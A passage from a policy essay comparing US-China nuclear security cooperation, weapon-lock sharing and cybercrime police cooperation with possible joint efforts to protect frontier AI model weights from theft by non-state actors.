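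The resolution's definition of a non-state actor would be useful for the second premise. It covers a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. By that definition, a contractor in Chengdu who steals weights for himself is a non-state actor, even if he does other work for the police. The two governments could still argue about who had sent him, but they have already agreed to classify people by the specific activity.

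The Nuclear Security Summits relied on voluntary pledges rather than legal obligations. President Obama hosted the first in Washington in 2010, and others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Each leader brought pledges their country could carry out alone, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium or building a training center. At the next summit, other leaders could ask what had become of those pledges. Ukraine sent away the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012. Between 2012 and 2016, the number of countries with a kilogram or more of weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 to 24.

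The summits were close to what Sheehan has in mind for AI, with each government acting at home and exchanging information with the others. But they depended on a president willing to keep inviting other leaders, and they ended when Obama left office. Russia had already stayed away from the last one.

### American work with China after 2001

Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, spent much of the next two decades trying to restore them. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), he explains why the attempt failed on the military side and partly succeeded on the civilian side.

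In late 2003, Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to offer to restart cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who led Chinese weapons research, wanted a new letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Accusations of copying American work had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose own families seemed to believe them. Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian wouldn't drop the condition, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their program.

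The civilian institutes had no such dispute. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was mainly a problem for other countries, and it took several visits to change their minds. The 2008 Beijing Olympics then created a deadline for improving security. The main fear was a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material from places such as hospitals or factories. American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities near Olympic venues, which together held 7 million curies of radioactive material, and removed thousands of radioactive sources from other sites. *Technical Cooperation in U.S.–China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes further joint work on detecting nuclear material in shipping containers at Shanghai and Hong Kong.

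In January 2011, the two governments signed a memorandum to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing. It opened in March 2016. Its designers based the test facilities largely on those at Sandia National Laboratories, where Pregenzer worked. Security staff from across the Asia-Pacific region go there to learn how to test equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers, according to Thorpe (2026), a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that Nunn helped found.

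The center is the best nuclear example of help that reveals little sensitive information. American engineers could work on its alarms and classrooms without seeing a Chinese warhead, and neither country had to reveal how it guards any particular site. But the Americans couldn't see the results either. Hecker, who took part in the joint work, believes it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He admits, though, that the Americans aren't sure how much was adopted by the weapons sites, which learned from China's civilian institutes rather than directly from the United States.

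The two countries also cooperated in Africa. China had supplied Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors, each fueled by about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. In 2017 and 2018, American, Chinese and international specialists converted both reactors to a fuel that is useless for weapons, and the old fuel went back to China. One kilogram is far less than the 25 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses as its rough threshold for a bomb, but the Nigerian reactor was in the north, where the jihadist group Boko Haram was active. The conversions made the United States and China slightly safer, and neither gave anything up. The nearest equivalent for AI would be joint help for a lab in a third country whose security worried them both.

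Chinese espionage continued during this work. Pan, a nuclear policy researcher, cites the US Justice Department's account that Chinese hackers broke into the American reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating to transfer technology to China legally. In 2016, the year the center opened, US prosecutors charged a Chinese state nuclear company with illegally acquiring American know-how. In 2018, the US government heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, partly because of theft, and several joint projects ended.

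In the 1990s, American experts helped China set up export controls to stop its companies from selling nuclear technology to other countries. China now uses the same system for a purpose nobody had planned, to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

### Talks between experts

From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran a program with Chinese nuclear experts, many of them from the academy that designs China's warheads. American foundations paid for most of it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops in Beijing. At one, young specialists from both countries invented ways for terrorists to get radioactive material and attack an imaginary city. At the next, they worked out how well different sets of detectors would have stopped some of those attacks.

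The organizers had the experts discuss which threats a security system should stop and left each country to design its own, because American officials were worried about technology leaking to China, and China could by then build any security equipment it wanted. Labs could hold a similar exercise about stolen model weights with an imaginary lab and gang, so nobody would have to bring real weights or describe real defenses. It is hard to tell how much the Stanford workshops achieved before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Brandt and Hecker point to strong attendance and Chinese requests to continue, but they concede that such programs are difficult to measure.

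Official cooperation has lapsed too. NTI (2026) says competition between the two countries has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". Experts still meet, and on July 28 and 29, 2026, a group from both countries met at the center to discuss security rules for new kinds of reactor and the use of AI to detect intruders and track material. Thorpe reports that they agreed humans should stay involved in all decisions about AI inside nuclear facilities. The talks were unofficial (Track II), so the agreement binds neither government.

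Officials may be getting interested again. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites an October CNN report that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea first. CNN called the discussions informal and preliminary, and Reuters could not confirm them.

### Which of the conditions hold today

Nuclear cooperation with Russia began when Russia badly needed money and the United States could provide it. No Chinese AI lab needs American money to guard its weights, and Beijing would probably refuse it, as Russia did once it could pay for its own security. This difference is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, because basic security advice costs little, and if each country pays for its own security, neither has much reason to demand to inspect the other's labs.

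A bigger problem is that Chinese AI labs are only months behind American ones and are unlikely to accept the role of pupil. In the nuclear case, Russia accepted help because it was weak, and China because it was a latecomer and, in Hecker's words, "eager to learn". An arrangement between equals, like the Global Initiative, would suit the AI labs better. The United States may also be unwilling to help. Hecker sees little support in American politics for more cooperation with China, and he finds a recent congressional report on Chinese exploitation of Energy Department research alarmingly similar to the accusations of 1999.

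Fear also encouraged cooperation. The 1991 coup frightened Americans into helping Russia, the attacks of 2001 made nuclear terrorism seem much more likely, and the Olympics made the danger feel real to Chinese officials. The closest equivalent in AI is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed companies and governments but killed nobody and involved no known theft of weights. China's commerce ministry has since cited non-state actors to justify export controls, so both governments now express this fear in public. It is probably still much weaker than the fear of nuclear terrorism was after 2001. Waiting for a worse incident before cooperating would be a bad plan, because nobody can take stolen weights back.

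Working ties between scientists are in better shape. American and Chinese AI researchers publish at the same conferences, and many researchers at American labs studied in China. But the engineers who guard the weights matter most here, and they probably have much less contact with their counterparts. Hecker's relationships took decades to build, and they survived the break of 1999 because academics and retired officials could keep meeting when government laboratories couldn't. AI already has some Track II dialogues of this kind, though an American lab that sent its head of security to one in Beijing would have to justify the decision at home.

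*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, lists this year's failures in nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor, and a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. However, the paper also finds that concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation outside traditional arms control. AI may therefore currently be an easier subject for Washington and Beijing than nuclear weapons.

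### Nuclear material and model weights compared

Good conditions would not be enough if the methods that protect uranium don't work for a file. The table compares the two.

| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Perfect and almost free |
| Taking stock | Staff weigh and measure it, with some error | Staff can count the copies they know about |
| Signs of theft | Missing material; radiation at a border | Unusual logins or data flows |
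| Owner | Governments and closely regulated companies | Mostly private companies with few security rules |
| Loss of value | Takes thousands of years or more | Open models catch up in about half a year |
| Scarce input | The material itself | Chips for training, but hardly for running |
| Does the rival state want to steal it? | Not much, if it has plenty | Yes |

Some of the most effective methods for securing nuclear material would not work for model weights, because weights can be copied. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. Over the following two decades, the United States bought 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons, diluted to make reactor fuel. Terrorists can't steal uranium that has gone into a power plant. But a government that bought a set of weights to keep them from terrorists could never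 be sure that the seller had deleted every copy.

Uranium and model weights can both be stolen in amounts too small for routine accounting to detect. The engineer at Luch escaped notice because his plant couldn't measure its uranium exactly, and a thief could similarly copy weights slowly enough to stay under a lab's data limit. A careful inventory at Luch would eventually have shown that 1.5 kilograms were missing, but an inventory can't reveal that weights were copied, because the original file is still there.

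Private ownership of model weights makes an agreement harder to sign. Russia's uranium belonged to the state, so the American and Russian governments could settle who would go to which site and what they would install. The US government can't promise China that Anthropic or OpenAI will protect their weights in a particular way unless the companies agree or a law requires it. Such a law can work, as it does in the nuclear industry, where private companies run most American power plants and federal inspectors check their security. AI companies also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, whereas an unpaid guard in Siberia in 1993 had no such reason to protect plutonium.

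The short life of a model leaves less time to reach an agreement, but also much less to guard. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so a security upgrade that took Russia ten years was still worth finishing, while an AI agreement that took ten years to negotiate would come too late for every model that exists today. However, Russia had to guard hundreds of tonnes of material left over from decades of production, whereas only a few companies at any time have models that are clearly ahead of the open ones.

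Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to fissile material. The comparison works well for training a model, which takes scarce computing power, but badly for running a stolen one. Anyone with enough money and a plausible company name can rent a server, whereas nobody legally sells bomb-grade uranium to strangers. Chips still limit how much work a thief can get out of the model, so governments that tracked them might notice a gang running thousands of copies, but they would probably miss a terrorist cell that needed only one.

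### In defense of the comparison

Someone who defends the comparison can accept nearly all of these differences and reply that the comparison was always about motives. On this view, the United States should want a Chinese lab's weights guarded for the same reason it paid to guard Russian uranium.

Model weights are also more like enriched uranium than they first appear. Enriching uranium is the hardest part of making a simple nuclear bomb, and training is by far the most expensive part of making a model. A thief who steals enriched uranium or trained weights skips the step he could not manage alone. Because weights are so easy to copy, it is more urgent to guard them at the source. Nuclear experts reached the same conclusion about uranium, because a few kilograms are very hard to find once a smuggler has them.

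This is a good defense of the goal, but not all of the methods would work for AI weights. The United States and China could reuse the parts of nuclear security that deal with people and buildings, such as keeping material in fewer places, requiring two people for sensitive jobs, watching for corrupt insiders and training guards together. They could not reuse the methods that rely on buying up dangerous material, counting it or catching it at the border. Each country could apply most of the remaining methods in its own labs after taking advice from the other, so losing the rest matters less than it would if the plan depended on inspections.

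The point in the last row of the table is the hardest to answer. The United States had all the plutonium it wanted, so American spies lost almost nothing when Russia's was protected from thieves. The United States and China, by contrast, would each like to have the other's best models. But 24 of the Russian sites held complete warheads, and American intelligence would surely have liked to examine one. Better security at those sites must have made that at least a little harder. The United States paid for it anyway, because a warhead in the hands of terrorists would have been much worse than a missed chance to study one.

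## Sharing protective technology with a rival: the case of nuclear weapon locks

American engineers could install fences and alarms at Russian sites without anyone explaining how a warhead works. But whoever designs a lock inside the warhead has to know how the weapon is armed. Such locks are therefore a harder test of the fourth premise, that rivals can help each other protect something without revealing its secrets.

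A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It is a switch in the circuits that arm the weapon. Without the right code, the arming signal doesn't get through, so a thief or a mutinous officer can't set off the bomb. The first American locks were fairly simple and took a short numeric code. Later ones sit deep inside the weapon, allow only a few wrong guesses, and are very hard to bypass without wrecking the weapon.

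The United States developed the locks because it was worried about its own weapons. In late 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American soldier. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, pressed for a technical solution, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans and started a war that neither government wanted. A lock would make that less likely without stopping American spies from learning about Soviet weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. The Soviet Union later built its own, though it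 is unclear how much American openness contributed.

### Why some countries got help and others did not

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) tries to explain why the United States did not always share nuclear safety technology with other nuclear powers. A country with good safety technology should want every nuclear power to have it, because an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion anywhere threatens everyone. The United States helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, during some of the worst years of the Cold War, but later refused China and Pakistan, with which it was on much better terms.

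The usual explanation is that governments help a rival secure its weapons only when the gain in safety outweighs the drawbacks. Helping can be unpopular at home, seem to reward a country for building the bomb, and pass on knowledge that improves its weapons or spreads to others. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this explanation leaves too much unexplained. After September 2001, for example, the United States had a very strong interest in securing Pakistan's weapons against extremists.

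Ding's own explanation is based on how complex the technology is. Engineers can design a simple lock themselves once they know that a coded switch can block the arming signal. A complex lock also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up through practice and rarely write down, such as how a technician might get around the lock. Engineers have to talk at length to pass this on. But a modern lock is integrated with the rest of the weapon, so these conversations keep coming close to secrets that neither side may reveal. Ding argues that engineers can handle such conversations only if they already work together and trust each other.

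| Country | Years | Technology | Did engineers already work together? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Hardly | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | A little, on other subjects | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Hardly | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Yes | Shared |

After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration considered offering Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons but decided against it, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers to build nuclear weapons. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch"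 that would let Washington disable their weapons. They could have let American engineers install the locks and explain how they worked, but the engineers would then have seen the weapons.

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. In December 1994 their governments signed an agreement on exchanging information about warhead safety and security. The scientists worked under rules set in advance and discussed methods rather than the designs of particular weapons.

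The four cases fit Ding's theory, but they are few, and Russia differed from China and Pakistan in other ways. Its nuclear complex was in crisis, so Washington was more frightened. Its scientists also knew about as much as the Americans did, so the United States had less to give away. These differences may have been enough to make sharing worthwhile, which would support the cost-benefit explanation.

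### American and Chinese weapons scientists

In 1982, eight years before Ding's case begins, China asked for American help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. The request went to Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had left for private industry and was visiting China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts also let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. Hecker writes that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

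Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weaker for China than for Pakistan, because the treaty recognizes China as a nuclear power. American secrecy laws were probably a bigger obstacle.

Chinese weapons scientists remained eager for contact. In June 1990 they received five American visitors at Lop Nur and other weapons sites, although they knew three had ties to American intelligence. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the three main American weapons laboratories. It also asked to see the Nevada test site, in return for the Americans' access to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

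Hecker went to China twice that year. He and his colleagues concluded from these contacts that China relied on strict procedures, rather than weapon design, to keep its weapons safe. The weapons apparently lacked a feature that prevents a nuclear blast if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident. This left them vulnerable to accidents and terrorists, so the United States had good reason to help. The Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in working on weapons safety and security.

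Washington approved an exchange program in July 1994 but limited it to arms control and nonproliferation. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. He hoped that success with those subjects would build enough trust to move on to weapons safety. Instead, the Americans lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

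Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia National Laboratories, shows how slowly the work went in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). The two sides held workshops in 1996 and 1997 to find subjects they could work on together, and each paid its own costs. By mid-1998 they had a glossary of terms for securing nuclear material, which the Chinese were still reviewing.

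Even seemingly harmless subjects could involve weapons secrets. The Americans proposed a joint study of mining tremors in both countries, which would have helped monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because the data might have revealed how powerful those tests were.

The program also had successes. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours to a workshop on export controls in August 1997, and the US embassy called it the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex. In mid-1998 the two countries held a joint demonstration near Beijing of equipment for guarding nuclear material, but they had not yet discussed locks.

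### The Cox Report and the break of 1999

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile program. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the report, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The public version, released in May 1999, said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which the United States puts on its submarine-launched missiles.

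The main evidence about the W88 was a Chinese document that an informant had given the CIA in 1995. *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), found that Cox's committee gave little support for many of its claims and no way to tell what China had learned through spying and what it had learned from published sources or its own work. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) notes that one of the committee's own members, John Spratt, thought it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had given China design information on a par with America's.

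Still, according to Hecker, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, which had probably sped up its later work. But the panel also said that contacts between the laboratories might be valuable for nuclear safety, and urged the government to assess them separately.

The evidence doesn't show that the exchanges caused the leak. The informant's document reportedly dates from 1988, six years before the program began. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says elaborate controls governed the exchanges from the start. Livermore took part in the exchanges and had an interest in defending them, but Prindle had described the same close supervision before the committee published anything.

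According to the Acronym Institute, the committee recommended that government inspectors examine the risks of the exchanges. By then cooperation was collapsing. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contacts, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for the next few years.

China's weapons scientists had also been working with Russia's weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, and a 2020 letter from the head of China's weapons academy shows that the cooperation was continuing. Hecker and his colleagues suspected as early as 1994 that Russia had helped China with permissive action links. If they were right, the American refusal didn't keep the locks from China. The United States also lost one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese program.

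The China case only partly supports Ding's argument. The scientists never built a working relationship that would have let them discuss locks safely. But many of them wanted to, and officials who feared espionage kept them away from weapons safety. So distrust between the governments explains the weak ties between the scientists at least as well as those ties explain the refusal to share locks. Trust between scientists is probably necessary for sharing complex technology, but it isn't enough if politicians can end the work within months.

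### What AI labs could share

On Ding's theory, the two countries could share some knowledge about protecting model weights right away, while other knowledge would take years of joint work to share. The table sorts this knowledge by how hard it is to share.

| What one side shares | Nuclear example | Example for model weights | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ideas | A coded switch can block the arming signal | Keep few copies; limit outgoing data | Almost none |
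| Published standards | International guidelines for guarding uranium | The SL5 standard | A little, to agree on what the terms mean |
| Detailed designs | A lock's circuits and how they fit the warhead | How one lab's data limits and encryption fit its other systems | A lot, between engineers |
| Equipment | A finished lock | Tamper-resistant servers | A lot, plus a way to check for hidden access |

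General ideas and published standards can reach Chinese labs the way McNaughton's speech reached the Soviet Union. A standard doesn't tell engineers everything they need to know, but Chinese technology companies employ many security specialists who can work out the rest. The glossary of the 1990s suggests that even agreeing on terms takes time, though doing so reveals very little.

Ding's theory matters most for detailed designs. To get useful advice on limiting outgoing data, a lab would have to explain how it splits a model across chips, what its researchers need to copy, and how much data normally leaves. A competitor could learn a lot from this about the model's size and how efficiently the lab runs it. The most useful information might also be embarrassing, such as which alarms the staff ignore. American and Chinese security engineers have hardly worked together, so they are unlikely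 to have such conversations soon.

Equipment may need less explanation than a design because it can arrive in a sealed box with a manual, but the buyer, like Pakistan, then has to worry about what the supplier may have hidden inside. The danger is arguably worse for an AI lab, because hidden access to a server could let the supplier copy the model, while a hidden switch in a nuclear lock could disable the weapon. A lab could take the equipment apart to check, but the supplier would then have to reveal how it works.

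Fortunately, most of what keeps out terrorists and gangs belongs in the first two rows. SL3 is mostly good computer security that engineers already understand. SL5 is closer to a modern permissive action link, because it depends on specialized hardware and changes how the whole lab works.

### Could security advice make China's AI more capable?

A January 2025 RAND commentary uses the history of permissive action links to argue for early contact with Chinese experts, but warns against sharing safety technology. Many techniques that make AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, developers can use human ratings to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies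 that are short of chips.

The commentary compares such technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. Similarly, a more reliable model is more likely to be used in a weapons system or a power grid, where its remaining faults could do more harm. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management, warning signs of dangerous abilities, and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

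None of RAND's examples involves guarding weights, and its warning seems much weaker when applied to weight security. Limiting outgoing data doesn't improve a model, and neither does requiring two people to approve a copy. Strict security usually slows research down. To those who say China will discover everything anyway, RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter. But this applies to techniques that improve models, and basic security advice contains few of them.

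The warning still partly applies to detailed designs, which could reveal how an American lab runs its models efficiently. The seatbelt argument also applies, since a Chinese lab that trusted its security might take on military work it would otherwise have avoided. This effect is probably small for general advice, because a lab that wants military contracts has plenty of reason to improve its security even without American help.

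Talks on incident reporting are a sensible place to start, but they may not build the relationships that Ding considers essential. If only diplomats and lawyers attend, the engineers who guard the weights will still be strangers when their governments need them to cooperate. Yang Fujia, the physicist who arranged many of the early nuclear visits, advised Hecker to come to China either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". Security engineers could likewise meet apart from the officials to work out what counts as a theft of weights and how to describe a stolen file without sending a copy. Each side would learn how the other works without having to explain its own defenses.

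## Police cooperation between the United States and China on cybercrime

A gang that steals model weights commits an ordinary crime, so the United States and China might be able to deal with it through ordinary police work. That would make the fourth premise much easier to satisfy, because police can trace a server and arrest its users while learning little or nothing about how a lab protects its weights.

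### Legal assistance, extradition and the UN convention

The main legal tool is a mutual legal assistance agreement that the United States and China signed in Beijing in June 2000. The *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000), available in "The World and Japan" Database, lets each country ask the other to help with a criminal investigation by finding people, taking statements, searching premises and seizing evidence. Requests pass between the US Attorney General and China's Ministry of Justice.

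Either government can refuse to help if the act is not a crime on its own territory, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests". These grounds are broad enough to cover almost any case involving frontier AI. A government that wants to refuse must first discuss whether it could help under certain conditions, and then give its reasons.

The two countries have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, but they still sometimes hand over fugitives. In July 2026 China gave the United States a murder suspect, days after the United States had sent back a fugitive accused of kidnapping and killing Chinese citizens abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). Neither government had an obvious reason to protect these people, but either might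 want to protect a talented hacker.

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, would fill some of the gaps. It would require members to outlaw hacking, keep a contact point open at all hours and quickly preserve electronic data when another member asks. The United States already has similar duties under the older Budapest Convention, but China never joined it. China signed the new convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, as did 70 other countries and the European Union.

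The United States has not signed the UN Cybercrime Convention. By December 4, the convention had 96 signatories, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It is therefore unlikely to help with a theft of weights in the next year or two, even if the United States decides to sign.

Dawn's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups* (2025) reported that technology companies and human rights groups opposed the convention. One reason is that members would share electronic evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison. A government could set that penalty for insulting its president and then ask other countries for a critic's emails. Members may refuse requests they believe are political persecution, but they are not required to.

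Russia proposed the convention and originally wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The final version mostly covers hacking, fraud and other familiar crimes. Propp worries that a UN meeting in January, on whether to negotiate an additional protocol, will give Russia another chance. Member states also haven't agreed how far outside groups may take part in the conference that will oversee the convention, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

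### The Obama–Xi accord of 2015

The United States and China made their most ambitious attempt to cooperate against hacking in September 2015, after years of American complaints that China was stealing companies' secrets. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security.

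In a less famous part of the accord that is more relevant to gangs, each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well the two governments had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The Justice Department announced that the US delegation would include the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and that the Chinese one would include the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security.

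Commercial hacking fell. The American security company FireEye studied 182 break-ins at US targets by 72 Chinese groups. It counted more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015 and a handful after the accord, according to The Cipher Brief.

But CyberScoop noted that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking that May, and Xi was also tightening his control of the army. American intelligence officials thought that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the intelligence agencies, according to China Digital Times (2016). The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect. Some may have found other victims, since the security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defense, nuclear and aviation companies almost tripled in early 2016, according to the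 Council on Foreign Relations.

The accord probably sped up a decline that had other causes. That was a real achievement for American companies, but a similar decline would do less to protect model weights. Most companies are much safer if thefts of ordinary trade secrets fall from sixty to five, but even five successful thefts of frontier weights would give the thieves the frontier models. An article in Lawfare argues that private companies supported the accord by showing that China was mostly keeping its word. They could show this because there were dozens of break-ins to count, whereas thefts of weights would probably be too rare to reveal a trend.

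The promise to help with criminals is harder to judge. Around the time of the summit, Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers at Washington's request. In December 2015 Xinhua reported that private hackers were behind the theft of millions of US government personnel records. American officials had suspected the Chinese state, and they had no good way to check whether the police had arrested the right people.

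The ministers met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met only once, in October 2017. The trade war began the next year. In late 2018 a senior NSA official said China was breaking the 2015 pledge, and US prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security.

### Drugs and online scams

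Cooperation against drugs has lasted longer, with one major interruption. China suspended it in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. China also suspended legal assistance in criminal cases and cooperation against transnational crime in the same announcement, so an American lab whose model weights were stolen that month would probably have got no help from China. Drug cooperation resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

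Police cooperation between the United States and China has grown a lot. In January 2026 the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, set up a joint working group on drugs. In early May American officials gave China information about two suspects who were selling ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids. Chinese police arrested 21 people in mid-August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

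The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News pointed out that the chemicals were not on China's list of controlled substances. Chinese police can evidently find a way to act on an American tip even when the law doesn't fit the case perfectly. But they are not always quick. Also in August, a court in Wuhan jailed a father and son for selling drug ingredients abroad, three years after the US Drug Enforcement Administration first reported the case, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

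The best recent example of cooperation against online crime is a series of raids in Dubai in April 2026. Police closed at least nine scam centers and arrested at least 276 people, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). The gangs had tricked Americans into fake cryptocurrency investments. US agents traced them through victims' complaints, financial records and data from Meta, according to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai*.

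Dubai's police led the raids, so neither the United States nor China had to let the other's officers operate on its territory. The gangs also had nothing that either government wanted for itself. A gang in Shenzhen with an American model would be a harder case, because the raid would take place in China and the Chinese government might want the model.

The FBI and the Chinese ministry now have four working groups, on online fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs and fugitives. FBI Director Kash Patel told Winter (2026, *Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia*) that officers from the two sides talk every day, visit each other in alternate months, and share information only on those four subjects. None of the groups covers breaking into a company to steal its files, although the online fraud group might cover a gang that used a stolen model for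 fraud.

### A stolen model in Shenzhen

Suppose a gang in Shenzhen breaks into an American lab and copies two terabytes of weights. It puts one copy on a server rented from a Chinese cloud company and keeps another on disks in an apartment. A week later the lab notices the break-in, traces the data to the cloud company's network and calls the FBI.

The FBI can phone its Chinese contacts the same day, but those contacts may want a formal request before searching anything. In urgent cases, the 2000 agreement lets the Justice Department make the request by phone or email, if China accepts it, and follow up in writing within fifteen days. The request has to summarize the facts, name the crimes and, as far as possible, describe exactly what to search. China can then ask for more detail, or postpone the search if it would interfere with a Chinese investigation, so the case could stall for weeks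 even if China never refuses the request.

The request also reveals secrets to Chinese officials. They learn that a copy of the model is in Shenzhen, and roughly where. They also learn how long the lab took to notice the theft, and perhaps which of its alarms worked. China must keep the request confidential if the United States asks it to. But the agreement's explicit ban on using information for other purposes binds only the country that asks for help, so the agreement does not clearly stop Chinese officials from using what they learn from the request.

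Next, someone has to preserve the evidence before the gang deletes it. American investigators can order an American cloud company to keep an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant. They can't do this in China, where the law requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign police any data stored in the country. The 2000 agreement allows China to freeze and seize evidence, but it sets no deadline. If Chinese police save the server's contents, they will also have a copy of the weights.

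Police then have to recognize the file. They usually do this by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A hash reveals almost nothing about the model, but it changes completely if the thief alters a single number, so a thief who had rounded the weights to fit them on a smaller server would escape detection. The lab could instead send a few thousand of the model's weights, with their positions in the file, and police could check whether the suspect file had similar numbers in the same places. That would reveal a little about the model's structure, and a careful thief could defeat the check by rearranging the file.

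The requirement that the act be a crime in both countries should be a smaller obstacle, because both outlaw hacking and the theft of trade secrets, and both can punish someone who knowingly buys stolen data or secrets from a hacker. To prove that the weights were a trade secret, though, the lab would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them, which would mean describing its defenses to a court in a country whose spies would like to get past them. Prosecutors could avoid some of this disclosure by charging only the break-in. If the gang had distilled the model instead of stealing the weights, the request would probably fail, because China's commerce ministry defends distillation as a normal technique.

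Chinese police could arrest the gang fairly easily if they wanted to, but they might never do so if one of its members also did jobs for a state agency. Any trial would almost certainly be in China. The agreement allows American investigators to attend the questioning of witnesses and ask questions themselves, as far as Chinese law permits, so they might learn who else had bought the file.

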